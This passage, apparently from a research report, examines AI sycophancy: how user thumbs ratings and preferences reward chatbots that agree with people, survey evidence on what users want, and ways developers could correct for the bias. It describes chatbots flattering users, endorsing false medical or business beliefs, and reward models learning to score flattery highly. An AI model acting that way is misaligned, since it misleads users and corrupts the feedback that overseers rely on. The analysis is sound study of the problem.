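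OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a method that would suit the study of sycophancy, though it also has no section with sycophancy in its title. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. An automated grader then looks for answers that break the rules. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would violate its harassment policy. When it checked the method on an older model, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

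Using real conversations in this way would let a developer count how often a new model agrees inappropriately before releasing it, without asking users whether they liked the answers. It would probably miss some of the harm, because the new model writes only the final answer and the earlier ones came from the old model. The simulation therefore won't show whether the new model's flattery early in a conversation leads a user to make bolder claims later.

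The cards also describe a use of feedback that depends less on users' approval. For both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had reported a factual error and tested whether the new model also made errors in them. Axios reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in such conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make any error or to repeat the one the user had reported, and that it also did better on emotional reliance.

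Users' reports determine which conversations go into this test. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.5 Instant, a separate model with web access then looks for factual errors, so a user who wrongly objects to a correct answer should not teach the chatbot to back down. As with thumbs ratings, though, users report only the mistakes they notice, so the test probably misses the ones that please them.

In the training sections of these cards, OpenAI does not mention thumbs ratings and refers only in general terms to information that users provide, or to diverse datasets. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from those sections whether the signal OpenAI added in April 2025 is still part of the reward, or how much weight it has.

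## What users say they want from a chatbot

In surveys and interviews, people say what they want from a chatbot, usually with no answer in front of them, whereas thumbs ratings and A/B tests record how people react to answers. In one international survey, people asked for truthfulness more often than anything else, which seems at odds with experiments in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that agreed with them.

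### Truth, in several meanings

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The answers are from PRISM, a public dataset whose participants also talked to chatbots and chose between the chatbots' replies. The survey asked people to imagine "instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and anything they did not want to see.

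Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers. The next most common requests were for friendly or caring help (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%). People also wanted the chatbot to be careful, for example by admitting when it was unsure (18%), and objected to a chatbot that was biased or tried to influence them (18%). These percentages are approximate because two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately.

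The categories did not include flattery or being challenged, so the survey doesn't measure how many people want either. Some respondents raised the subject themselves. A few wanted the truth even if "it hurts", one wanted answers that fitted their religious views, and another wanted the chatbot to "validate why I may feel certain ways".

People also meant different things by truth. Most wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and some wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. Someone who thinks experts hide unpopular facts can sincerely ask for truth and then reject an answer because it cites experts.

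The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as a record of what came to mind first. Respondents may have thought of truth because they had read about chatbots making things up. They may also have left out things they wanted but already had, such as support if they had only used supportive chatbots.

### Surveys that mention agreement

Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, asked about agreement more directly in a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. They asked "Does AI ever seem to..." and let people choose any number of items from a list. "Agree with you too much" was the most common complaint, at 35%. Another 27% said that AI seemed to want to keep them talking, and 38% chose nothing on the list.

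"Too much" implies that these people would prefer less agreement, at least sometimes. But because the question says "ever", one undeserved compliment would be enough for a yes. The other 65% may not have noticed any excessive agreement, or may have noticed it and not minded.

In the same survey, 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings and 19% disagreed. This question didn't measure whether they wanted validation. The heaviest users were the most likely to say that AI validates their feelings (72%, compared with 30% of the lightest users) and that it agrees with them too much (39%, compared with 23%). Heavy users have had more chances to notice both, and those who noticed have evidently kept using AI.

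Most people do not use chatbots for emotional or social purposes. Rainie and Husser classified 27% of the adults they screened as emotional or social users, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support. Someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets might be less tolerant of excessive agreement, or might see less of it.

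In a much larger set of interviews, some people brought up AI's agreeableness without being asked about it. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Claude asked them what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". In reply to the second question, 10.8% worried that AI was too agreeable or permissive, and 26.7% worried that it was unreliable.

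One American said that Claude had reinforced a false view of problems in their family and "should have been more critical of me". A Brazilian had the opposite complaint, that the chatbot had insisted on a mistake until the user took photos to prove it wrong. Both users wanted the chatbot to be right, and for the Brazilian that meant agreeing sooner.

The 10.8% figure probably isn't a good estimate of how many people dislike flattery. The question was about how AI might develop, so people who found flattery merely annoying had little reason to mention it. Everyone interviewed was already using Claude, and some may have been reluctant to criticise Claude when it was also the interviewer. Claude also sorted the answers, and some of its categories overlap. One user's complaint that AI was becoming "too optimized for avoiding discomfort" appears under excessive restriction, a worry for 11.7% of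 people, but it could also describe sycophancy.

### Users who complain and users who are grateful

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examines what people posted on Reddit's ChatGPT forum without being asked by researchers. The researchers searched the forum for 73 words and phrases related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They reworded quoted posts so that readers could not trace them.

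Many users were more irritated than alarmed. One wanted to scream each time the chatbot praised a programming question before answering it. Others had more serious complaints. Someone building a start-up deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported all of them. Another user had been sure that a project would succeed, but lost all motivation and gave up after concluding that this confidence had come from flattery. A user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave illness statistics on request and offered to find more, which made the anxiety worse.

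This last complaint shows how loosely people use the word. The chatbot did what the user asked, even though the user would have been better off if it hadn't. It did not endorse a false belief, and the statistics may have been accurate.

Other users were grateful for the same behaviour, especially those who were isolated, had low self-esteem or were dealing with trauma. Some said that validation had helped them recognise abuse, stop criticising themselves or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. Another user worried about a woman who had found ChatGPT helpful during a divorce although it never challenged her. Someone replied that this was apparently what she had needed.

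Much of what these users valued was sympathy, which does not require the chatbot to agree with a doubtful claim. Recognising abuse is harder to classify as either sympathy or agreement. If a user describes a partner's behaviour and the chatbot calls it abusive, it has accepted one side's account. That account may be accurate, and the chatbot's response may have got the user out of danger, but the posts contain only the user's view of how things turned out.

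The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% was seriously critical. The posts are better evidence that both attitudes exist than of how common either one is. The researchers counted words from lists associated with positive and negative emotions, a method that can easily count a sarcastic "brilliant" as praise. People who post about a chatbot's flattery also tend to have strong feelings about it.

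Some users also say openly that they want validation. One told the forum that they liked a lot of affirmation, and joked that this was why everyone else was getting irritatingly sycophantic answers.

### The protests over GPT-4o

The most visible demand for an agreeable chatbot came after OpenAI removed one, GPT-4o, from the models that ChatGPT users could choose. It did so on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Within hours, people protested on Reddit and other sites. Many said they had lost a friend, a confidant or a creative partner, and GPT-5 seemed cold to them. Others objected to losing a tool they had built their work around, or to having no warning.

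OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o within days. It also made GPT-5 warmer that month and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested again. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because most ChatGPT users do not pay and could not have chosen it.

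These users may have missed being agreed with, since GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests. But on the same day they also lost a warm manner, a familiar style and, for some, a character they had grown attached to over months, and people can grieve for a companion who often disagreed with them. GPT-5 also made a poor first impression because ChatGPT's router failed for part of the first day.

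Users also disagreed about what GPT-4o had been like. On the Reddit forum, someone who works in mental health praised it for telling people that it had taken courage to seek help, not just that they were wonderful. Another user said it had convinced people their trivial ideas were groundbreaking. A third remembered the April 2025 release as objective and thought the versions after May were the sycophantic ones, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's account.

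OpenAI could have tested whether the protesters missed GPT-4o's agreement by randomly assigning each of them one of two replacements. One would have had GPT-4o's warmth but been more willing to disagree, and the other would have been as agreeable as GPT-4o but with GPT-5's cooler manner. If most people given the warm version had been content, agreement would not have been the main thing they missed. The test could still have failed to detect attachment to GPT-4o itself, since some people would have rejected any replacement.

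### Three explanations for the conflict

Naveed and Fain introduce their experiment by contrasting the survey result on truthfulness with evidence that people favour agreement. Their participants marked down the accuracy-first chatbot, but different people had answered the survey, and about half of those respondents never mentioned truth. The survey also didn't make anyone choose between an accurate answer and a pleasant one. Someone who wants both truth and politeness can mark down an accurate chatbot that seems rude without being inconsistent.

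Some conflict probably remains, and there are at least three ways to explain it.

People may misreport what they want from a chatbot. Asking for truth sounds more respectable than asking for praise, so someone who has never thought about the question may say they want truth without meaning to deceive. The Reddit user who admitted to liking affirmation is an exception.

People may also want the truth in general but not at a particular moment. The bookkeeper could sincerely want a candid chatbot and still not want to hear about her savings on the evening she has decided to resign. Some Reddit users seem to have planned for such moments. One set up ChatGPT in advance to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct mistakes. In Anthropic's interviews, a South Korean user described talking to Claude instead of a friend during a difficult period because Claude understood them so well. After the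 friendship ended, the user regretted talking to Claude instead and called it "a stupid choice".

Or people may think that the agreeing answer is the true one. They would then see no conflict between asking for truth and rewarding agreement. The experiments in which participants saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased support this explanation, as do a few of the PRISM conversations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of these conversations at random and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct replies as propaganda.

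These are only a few cases, and the users who chose the mistaken answers may have liked something else about them. Still, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale reasonably point out that people who value truth could unknowingly make a model less truthful in this way.

To distinguish the three explanations, researchers could recruit people whose plans independent experts consider doubtful and ask each person to make three decisions. First, each person chooses whether a chatbot will be candid or supportive in their later conversations. The choice takes effect, which discourages answers that merely sound good. Next, they read one answer that endorses their plan and one that disputes it, and earn a bonus for picking the one the experts judged more accurate. Finally, they say which answer they would rather have received. The table shows what to expect from people who prefer the endorsement.

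| Explanation | Setting chosen in advance | Answer picked as more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| They misreport their wishes | Supportive | Either |
| They want truth in general, but not now | Candid | The one that disputes the plan |
| They think the agreeing answer is true | Candid | The one that endorses the plan |

Different people would probably fall into different rows, and the same person's row might vary by subject. The bonus would also not show whether someone believed the endorsement for sound reasons or out of wishful thinking. Testing that would take a design like Kunda and Klein's trivia game.

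Researchers could start with the existing PRISM data, which include both what people said they wanted and which answers they chose. They could check whether participants who asked for truthfulness chose fewer false answers than those who did not. If so, stated wishes would predict at least some of what people reward. If not, researchers could ask the participants who wanted truthfulness which answers they had thought were true.

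## Whether rewarding agreement is a bias to correct or a preference to respect

The company that runs the chatbot would still have to decide what to do with the bookkeeper's thumbs-up even if researchers learned exactly why she preferred the answer that called her plan brave. The company could treat her preference as a mistake and correct for it, or as what a customer wants and supply more of it. The choice depends partly on what it uses her rating for.

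### Evidence and votes

A developer can use a rating as evidence that an answer was good, for example that its advice was accurate, or as a vote for the kind of answer the asker wants. If the bookkeeper liked the praise because she hoped her savings would last, her thumbs-up is poor evidence about whether they will. But it may be a sound vote for encouragement, since she can want that whether or not the bakery succeeds. The difficulty is deciding how much authority to give that vote.

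Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* draws a similar distinction in politics. In what he calls social choice, neither side of a disagreement is right or wrong, and the aim is to treat both fairly. In collective decision-making, preferences can be true or false, and the people who matter morally are those the decision will help or harm.

Bias does far more damage when a developer treats ratings as evidence of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority is more reliable than its individual members if they judge independently and each does better than chance. Suppose 101 raters each have a 60% chance of picking the more accurate of two answers. The majority will pick it about 98% of the time. If wishful thinking lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority will pick it only about 16%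 of the time, and adding raters will lower that figure further.

The 45% figure is plausible. When only one of two answers wrongly agreed with the user, Chatbot Arena voters rejected that answer 45% of the time. This is an average, so voters may be reliable on some questions and badly wrong on others.

A thumbs-up is harder to interpret than a vote. Election officials count the ballots of wishful thinkers, but those voters know what they are voting on, while people rating a chatbot's answer with a thumbs-up button aren't given a specific question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers fairly measure what they would enjoy, but the same users might answer differently if asked whether such a chatbot should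 exist, because they would then think about the law and the stories' authors.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers have mostly been collecting evidence, even when they describe it as learning people's preferences. Annotators usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and the developer uses their judgements to teach a model that standard. This is a good description of paid annotators with written instructions, but it fits thumbs ratings less well because nobody gives the bookkeeper a standard to apply.

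### The case for correction

Many people who reward agreement seem to be mistaken about what they are rewarding, since participants in the experiments tended to see agreeing chatbots as unbiased. If they meant to reward an honest assessment, a developer who gives them more agreement isn't respecting their preference.

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, looks for a principled way to make this kind of correction. He is a utilitarian who thinks governments should try to give people what they want, but he argues that they may ignore some of a person's wants for reasons found in that person's own preferences. He calls this laundering, and several of his reasons carry over to chatbots.

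Choices often don't reflect people's preferences, because people lack full information, don't know what they will want later, or are influenced by how someone presented the options. Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* gives the example of a smoker who has repeatedly tried to quit and failed. Her failed attempts are better evidence of what she wants than the cigarettes she goes on buying.

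People also have preferences about their preferences. A novelist may wish she enjoyed criticism more than she does, and a developer who gave extra weight to her ratings of critical answers would be respecting that wish over her immediate reaction. Even when someone hasn't stated such a wish, it can sometimes be inferred from her other wishes. If a bookkeeper wants her bakery to survive, it is reasonable to infer that she wants to know what might close it.

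Goodin also describes reciprocal forbearance, in which each person gives up a preference on condition that everyone else does the same. The bookkeeper might enjoy a chatbot that flattered her, but she would not want it to flatter the landlord deciding whether he can double her rent, or the friend thinking of lending her money. If everyone had to have the same kind of chatbot, she might well choose a candid one.

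In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company can harm users while sincerely trying to please them. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine, but the guest who finished the crisps may have loved them or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

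In one model, a social media user has two selves, one impulsive and one that thinks ahead. After each post, there is some chance that the impulsive self takes over and moves on to the next post automatically. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the site at all, knowing how the impulsive self behaves.

In an example with invented numbers, each post is worth 1.5 units to the thoughtful self while she still wants to read, and takes up 1 unit of time that she could have spent elsewhere. After each post, there is an 80% chance that she still wants another. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing but still take time. She wants five posts per visit on average. The table shows what happens as the site becomes harder to leave.

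| Chance that impulse takes over after a post | Average posts per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | +2.5 |
| 50% | 6 | +1.5 |
| 70% | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 8, if she visited | −0.5, so she stays away |

A company that tracked the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user quit. It could not foresee her quitting from its data, because in this model visits can get longer either when posts get better or when they appeal more strongly to her impulsive self.

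The model is about scrolling, and giving a thumbs-up is more deliberate than failing to close an app. The model applies more directly to other measures that companies use, such as how often people return to a chatbot, which counted in favour of the GPT-4o update. But with both scrolling and rating, people's reactions in the moment can differ from what they would choose after time to reflect. Some Claude users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

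Finally, some of the harm falls on other people. In the quarrel experiments, affirmation made people less willing to apologise to someone who was not in the conversation. Ratings also affect other users, because a developer uses all the ratings to train one chatbot for everyone. Goodin accepts that we should leave individuals "to botch" some choices as they please, but he thinks this tolerance doesn't extend to preferences that feed into a collective decision. On this argument, the bookkeeper may ask for as much praise as she likes in her own conversation, but that doesn't entitle her to a say in whether the chatbot tells a stranger that his chest pain is nothing to worry about.

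### The case for respect

Adults often choose comfort over information. They avoid reviews of a film they love, or call the friend who will take their side, and few people think someone should stop them. In their study of Claude's users, Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone else is not a problem in itself. They add that the high ratings for conversations in which people handed over decisions might reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

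The idea of a wiser inner self is also open to doubt. Kleinberg and colleagues simply assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's real ones. Goodin admits that if preferences differ only in strength, there is no obvious reason to favour a weak wish to enjoy criticism over a strong dislike of it. He thinks favouring the weak wish requires a further reason, such as the person's self-respect. A novelist who says every year that she wants harsher feedback but always avoids it may be weak-willed, or she may want less criticism than she thinks a serious writer ought to want.

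Much agreement is warranted. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the answer moves towards it, and that movement comes at the expense of accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. To check the last condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. Warmth and genuine agreement pass this test, so developers have no reason to mark down agreement in general.

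Any correction would fall to developers, whose incentives don't make them good judges of what users need to hear. Developers earn more when users come back, which gives them a reason to flatter. They also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, which can make them more cautious than users would like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even companies with public-spirited missions have to raise money. They warn that an attempt to build one benevolent system for everybody would more likely end in "a tyranny of creator values".

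Asking what someone would want if she were better informed makes this problem worse, because the developer has to imagine the better-informed person. The bookkeeper would still be recognisably herself if she knew a little more about how long bakeries take to pay a wage. But if the developer also imagines her as calmer, more patient and less attached to the idea of working for herself, it is relying on the preferences of a different person, whom it has invented.

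Correcting for agreement can also introduce value judgements that go unnoticed. The quarrel experiments counted willingness to repair the relationship as the better outcome, but a chatbot trained to encourage repair in every case would give bad advice to a woman who has decided to leave a controlling husband. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering them if it substitutes its judgement for theirs.

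These objections are serious, but they don't show that a developer should train on raw ratings. Even that would be a choice about what users get, and a strange one, since it would give the most influence to the small minority of users who rate answers. The developer's partiality is a better reason to publish its rules and let outsiders dispute them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate and agree on standards for it.

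### Whether correction is paternalism

Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe. One example is a judge who keeps a defendant's previous convictions from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight.

In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends interfering with people's inquiry to improve their beliefs. He argues that people are overconfident about their own judgement, so they won't reliably adopt remedies for bias even if they care about the truth. He would allow interference when the evidence suggests it will leave everyone affected better informed and other reasons, such as moral ones, don't count against it.

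His premise fits the evidence on chatbots. Many people didn't notice sycophancy, and general warnings about it had little effect on how sure they were of being in the right. His condition that everyone should benefit is much harder to meet. A chatbot trained to challenge doubtful claims will sometimes challenge sound ones, so some people who were right to begin with will end up less well informed.

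Emma Bullock, a critic of epistemic paternalism, raises a different problem. If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, then epistemic paternalism is just paternalism and faces all the usual objections. If they matter for their own sake, it's unclear why that is enough to justify interfering with anyone. For example, if a man would be happier not knowing how long his father lay on the floor before he died, telling him would improve only his beliefs.

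A challenging answer also probably doesn't interfere with anyone's choices. The bookkeeper can read the warning about her savings, ignore it and sign the lease, whereas the juror can't consult the evidence that the judge withheld. The chatbot is more like an accountant who won't say the figures look good when they don't, and few people would say that this violates a client's autonomy. The objection is stronger if every available chatbot follows the same rules, because someone who wants an uncritical one then can't find it.

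Flattery can be paternalistic too. If a chatbot leaves out the warning because it might upset the bookkeeper, she doesn't get to decide for herself what she can cope with.

### Three compromises and three cases

A developer can treat some ratings that reward agreement as a bias to correct and others as a preference to respect. One compromise is to correct people on facts and defer to them on taste and values. Another is to respect a preference only when the user knows what she is choosing and what she is giving up. A third is to let users choose a style, such as gentle or blunt, but not falsehoods. All three sound reasonable in general but fail in particular cases.

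#### A false medical belief

A woman's doctor has prescribed tablets for high blood pressure. She feels fine, so she thinks her blood pressure must be normal and asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking the tablets. It replies that she knows her own body best, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up.

High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so she is wrong about the fact, and the rule about facts and values requires a correction. The same rule leaves it to her to weigh the side effects against the risk of a stroke. The informed-choice rule also requires a correction, because her thumbs-up rests on the false belief and so doesn't count as a preference for such answers. Under the style rule, the chatbot can word the correction gently but must still make it.

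This is the easiest case, but it becomes harder if the illness can't be cured. Suppose a dying man believes that a harmless diet of raw vegetables will save him. The belief could hurt him, even if objecting seems cruel, because he might spend his last good month preparing meals when he could have been visiting his daughter. Goodin considers a similar problem, in which doctors offer desperate patients a treatment that almost never works but can't make them worse. He argues that the offer can still harm them because the hope it creates distorts their plans.

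That argument depends on what the man would otherwise have done with the month, which a chatbot doesn't know. The informed-choice rule doesn't help much either. Nobody can make a fully informed choice to be deceived about a particular fact, because being fully informed would include knowing that fact. But he can choose not to discuss some things. If he says he doesn't want to hear survival figures, a chatbot can respect that without telling him that the diet will work.

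#### A risky business plan

The bookkeeper's question combines a fact, a value judgment and a forecast. The fact is how long new bakeries usually take to pay their owners a wage, though perhaps nobody has measured it well. The value judgment is how much she would mind losing her savings, which is up to her. The forecast is whether eight months will be enough for this bakery, and two experienced bakers might disagree about it.

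The rule about facts and values therefore gives the developer less guidance than it seems to, because it can require the chatbot to mention the risk but can't determine how much emphasis the risk deserves. Li and colleagues' honest adviser is a more useful standard here, since any competent adviser would have raised the savings. An answer that explained leases and permits but left out the savings would fail their test even if every sentence in it were true.

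If the chatbot has told her about the risk and she still wants encouragement, her thumbs-up is legitimate under the informed-choice rule. This seems right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, and helps the person decide for themselves. If the chatbot brought up the savings in every message after one clear warning, it would be nagging her.

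Goodin thinks people's later gratitude can justify some paternalism by governments, since voters can punish officials whose help they never come to appreciate. But gratitude is a poor test of her choice, because opening the bakery is a gamble. If it thrives, she will be glad nobody discouraged her, and if it fails, she'll wish someone had. Her reaction depends on how the bakery turned out, but the advice was good or bad before anyone could know that.

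The style rule is the hardest to apply because style affects content. She could reasonably set the chatbot to "encouraging", but an encouraging answer can mention the savings in half a sentence and then give three paragraphs to bakeries that succeeded. A developer who offers such a setting has to decide how brief a warning can be before users miss it.

#### A request for comfort after a bereavement

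A man's father died of a heart attack last week. He can't sleep, and he tells a chatbot that he misses his father and doesn't want advice. The chatbot says it is sorry and asks what his father was like. The man gives the answer a thumbs-up.

All three rules let him have what he asked for, because he knows what he wants and has made no doubtful claim for the chatbot to endorse. His rating is also close to the best possible evidence of the answer's quality, since the answer was meant to comfort him and he is the best judge of whether it did. Discounting the rating as a bias towards agreement would be a mistake.

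Suppose he adds that his father had complained of chest pain for days, and asks the chatbot to tell him that there was nothing he could have done. That may be false. Many kind people would say it anyway, and this is the strongest case for respecting his preference, because the lie would protect him and seemingly harm nobody. The rules about facts and about style both forbid it. But they don't require the chatbot to explain how treatable heart attacks are, and it can truthfully say that he didn't know then what he knows now. If a true answer can comfort him almost as well, there is little reason to lie. When no such answer exists, following these rules denies him comfort that the lie would have given.

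Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a reward model learns from judgements made in one context and is unlikely to remain a good guide outside it. If grieving users reward answers that soothe them and ask nothing of them, the reward model may also give high scores to answers in the same manner when a woman with high blood pressure asks about her tablets. The error would lie in using the grieving users' ratings to decide how to answer her, not in the ratings themselves.

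The informed-choice rule handles these cases better in principle than the other compromises, because it explains why the grieving man's rating deserves more respect than the patient's. It is also the least practical, since a developer rarely knows what the asker understood. The rule about facts is cruder but easier to apply, and it covers the most harmful errors.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

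Both companies have written down how their chatbots should handle this conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and instructions with more authority override those with less. This is meant to give users and outside developers as much control as possible within limits OpenAI sets. The default style is warm and empathetic, but people can change it. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it said users could override most of the guidelines.

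That version of the Model Spec says that the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". It may, but doesn't have to, politely push back when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". The Decoder quotes another line, in which OpenAI says it doesn't want "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI's more recent *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom, alongside safety, among the document's aims.

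Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on ranking instructions and more on the model's judgement. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people or try to keep them talking, and should care about how their lives go in the long run. It is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, which is close to the informed-choice rule. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

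The constitution is stricter about honesty than most people are, and rules out even white lies. In one of its examples, someone whose pet has died of a treatable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done. Claude can point out that things are clearer in hindsight, and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared. Claude would give much the same answer to the son whose father had chest pain.

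Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules lead to similar results for the bookkeeper. Anthropic says that Claude can express concern about a risky personal venture but should respect that the decision belongs to the person taking the risk. OpenAI likewise combines polite pushback with respect for users' freedom. The companies would probably differ most over a user who sincerely wants only praise. OpenAI's emphasis on user control gives that request more weight, while Anthropic would let Claude write a flattering speech as a performance but not sincerely tell the user that a weak plan is strong.

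Both documents describe how a chatbot should behave, not how it does behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow it. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train models on examples generated from documents like these, but human feedback remains central to training. A chatbot can therefore learn from a written rule not to dole out praise while learning from ratings that users like praise.

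## Ways to collect and weigh askers' ratings

Developers who want to use what askers know without also training on their wish for agreement can ask narrower questions, have someone else judge accuracy, wait to collect ratings until askers know how things turned out, give some ratings less weight, or use thumbs-downs only to find faults.

### Asking askers about what they know

A developer could replace the single thumbs button with questions about whether the answer addressed what the asker meant, whether it missed anything about their circumstances, and whether the advice worked. The developer would check accuracy separately, using an expert or a test such as running the code. This would keep the information only askers have without counting their opinion of the facts.

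*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) offers a model for such questions. Six annotators compared coding answers separately on seven points, including clarity, tone and awareness of context, and the researchers told them not to judge correctness. But the annotators judged on behalf of a user described to them, so the study doesn't show whether real askers can set aside their own view of what is correct.

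Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether asking about specific qualities stops agreement from raising ratings. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked about each kind of support separately, people rated the agreeing chatbot much higher for validation but about the same for practical advice. A developer who used only the advice question would have had little reason to prefer the agreeing version. But in Goldberg and colleagues' study, authors rated favourable reviewers about a point higher out of five for understanding the paper. Ratings of understanding can therefore still depend on whether the asker liked the verdict.

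Askers' beliefs are less likely to influence their ratings if the rating questions call for a fact. If an asker has to say which detail of their situation the answer got wrong, someone can check that claim. A developer could also have askers write down what they need before they see the answer, so that they can't adjust it afterwards. Both methods take more effort than a click, so fewer people would respond.

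If a developer adds a score for how well an answer seems to understand the asker to a score for accuracy, a flattering answer's high score for understanding can offset its errors. Developers can prevent this by first rejecting inaccurate answers and then using askers' ratings to choose among the rest.

### Ratings from people who did not ask

Using only independent annotators removes the asker's stake from the ratings but also discards the asker's knowledge. On the search queries where that knowledge mattered most, Chouldechova and Mease needed 43 outsiders to match 24 query owners. Hiring more annotators can make up for ordinary mistakes, but it can't supply a fact that none of them knows, such as the standing orders two cafés have promised the bookkeeper.

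Instructions can also bring some of the asker's wishes back into the ratings. The annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had to imagine that they had sent the prompt and rate how happy they would be with each answer. An annotator who imagines being the bookkeeper may imagine wanting praise. For ratings of accuracy, it would be safer to ask annotators whether an honest expert would have said something materially different.

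Annotators may also share the asker's mistaken belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting representative groups of annotators and deliberately sampling a range of views, which might better capture preferences against unwarranted agreement. For popular myths, annotators would also need expertise or reliable sources.

### Agreement among raters can hide a shared bias

Companies often check ratings by measuring how often raters agree. This detects careless raters, but a bias that raters share can increase agreement. Suppose 40% of raters would choose an answer that endorses a false claim, and the rest would choose the correction. Two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). If a shared wish for the claim to be true raises the 40% to 80%, they would agree 68% of the time, even though most raters now prefer the wrong answer.

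Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how such a bias changes the average rating. If a fraction *f* of ratings come from people whose preference has shifted by δ, the average shifts by *f* × δ. For example, when a fifth of ratings shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Their hypothesis concerns paid raters under stress, but the same arithmetic applies to askers who hope to hear that they are right.

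Raters who work under the same conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)). The three-point shift stays the same size but becomes harder to estimate.

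Developers also commonly check whether a reward model can predict ratings they kept out of its training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check cannot reveal a bias if the same group of raters supplied both the training and the test ratings. A reward model that has learned to score flattery highly will pass, because the raters scored flattery highly in the test data too.

Checking whether people repeat their own ratings doesn't help much either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers, and some repeated their comparisons in a second session. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore used only the stronger preferences to test models.

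With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. If the difference is real, keeping only strong preferences would remove some random error, but biased ratings could make up a larger share of what remains. The bookkeeper, for example, may strongly dislike the warning about her savings and still dislike it as much next week. To detect a bias that the raters share, a developer needs evidence from outside the group, such as questions with known answers, ratings from people with nothing at stake, or a record of what happened later.

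### Rating an answer after the outcome

People who rate advice as soon as they get it are predicting how well it will work, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators the consequences before they rate. The chatbot gives its advice, a user acts on it, and another model simulates what happens next. The evaluator then rates the conversation knowing that outcome. Because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised, raising false hopes doesn't earn the chatbot a better rating.

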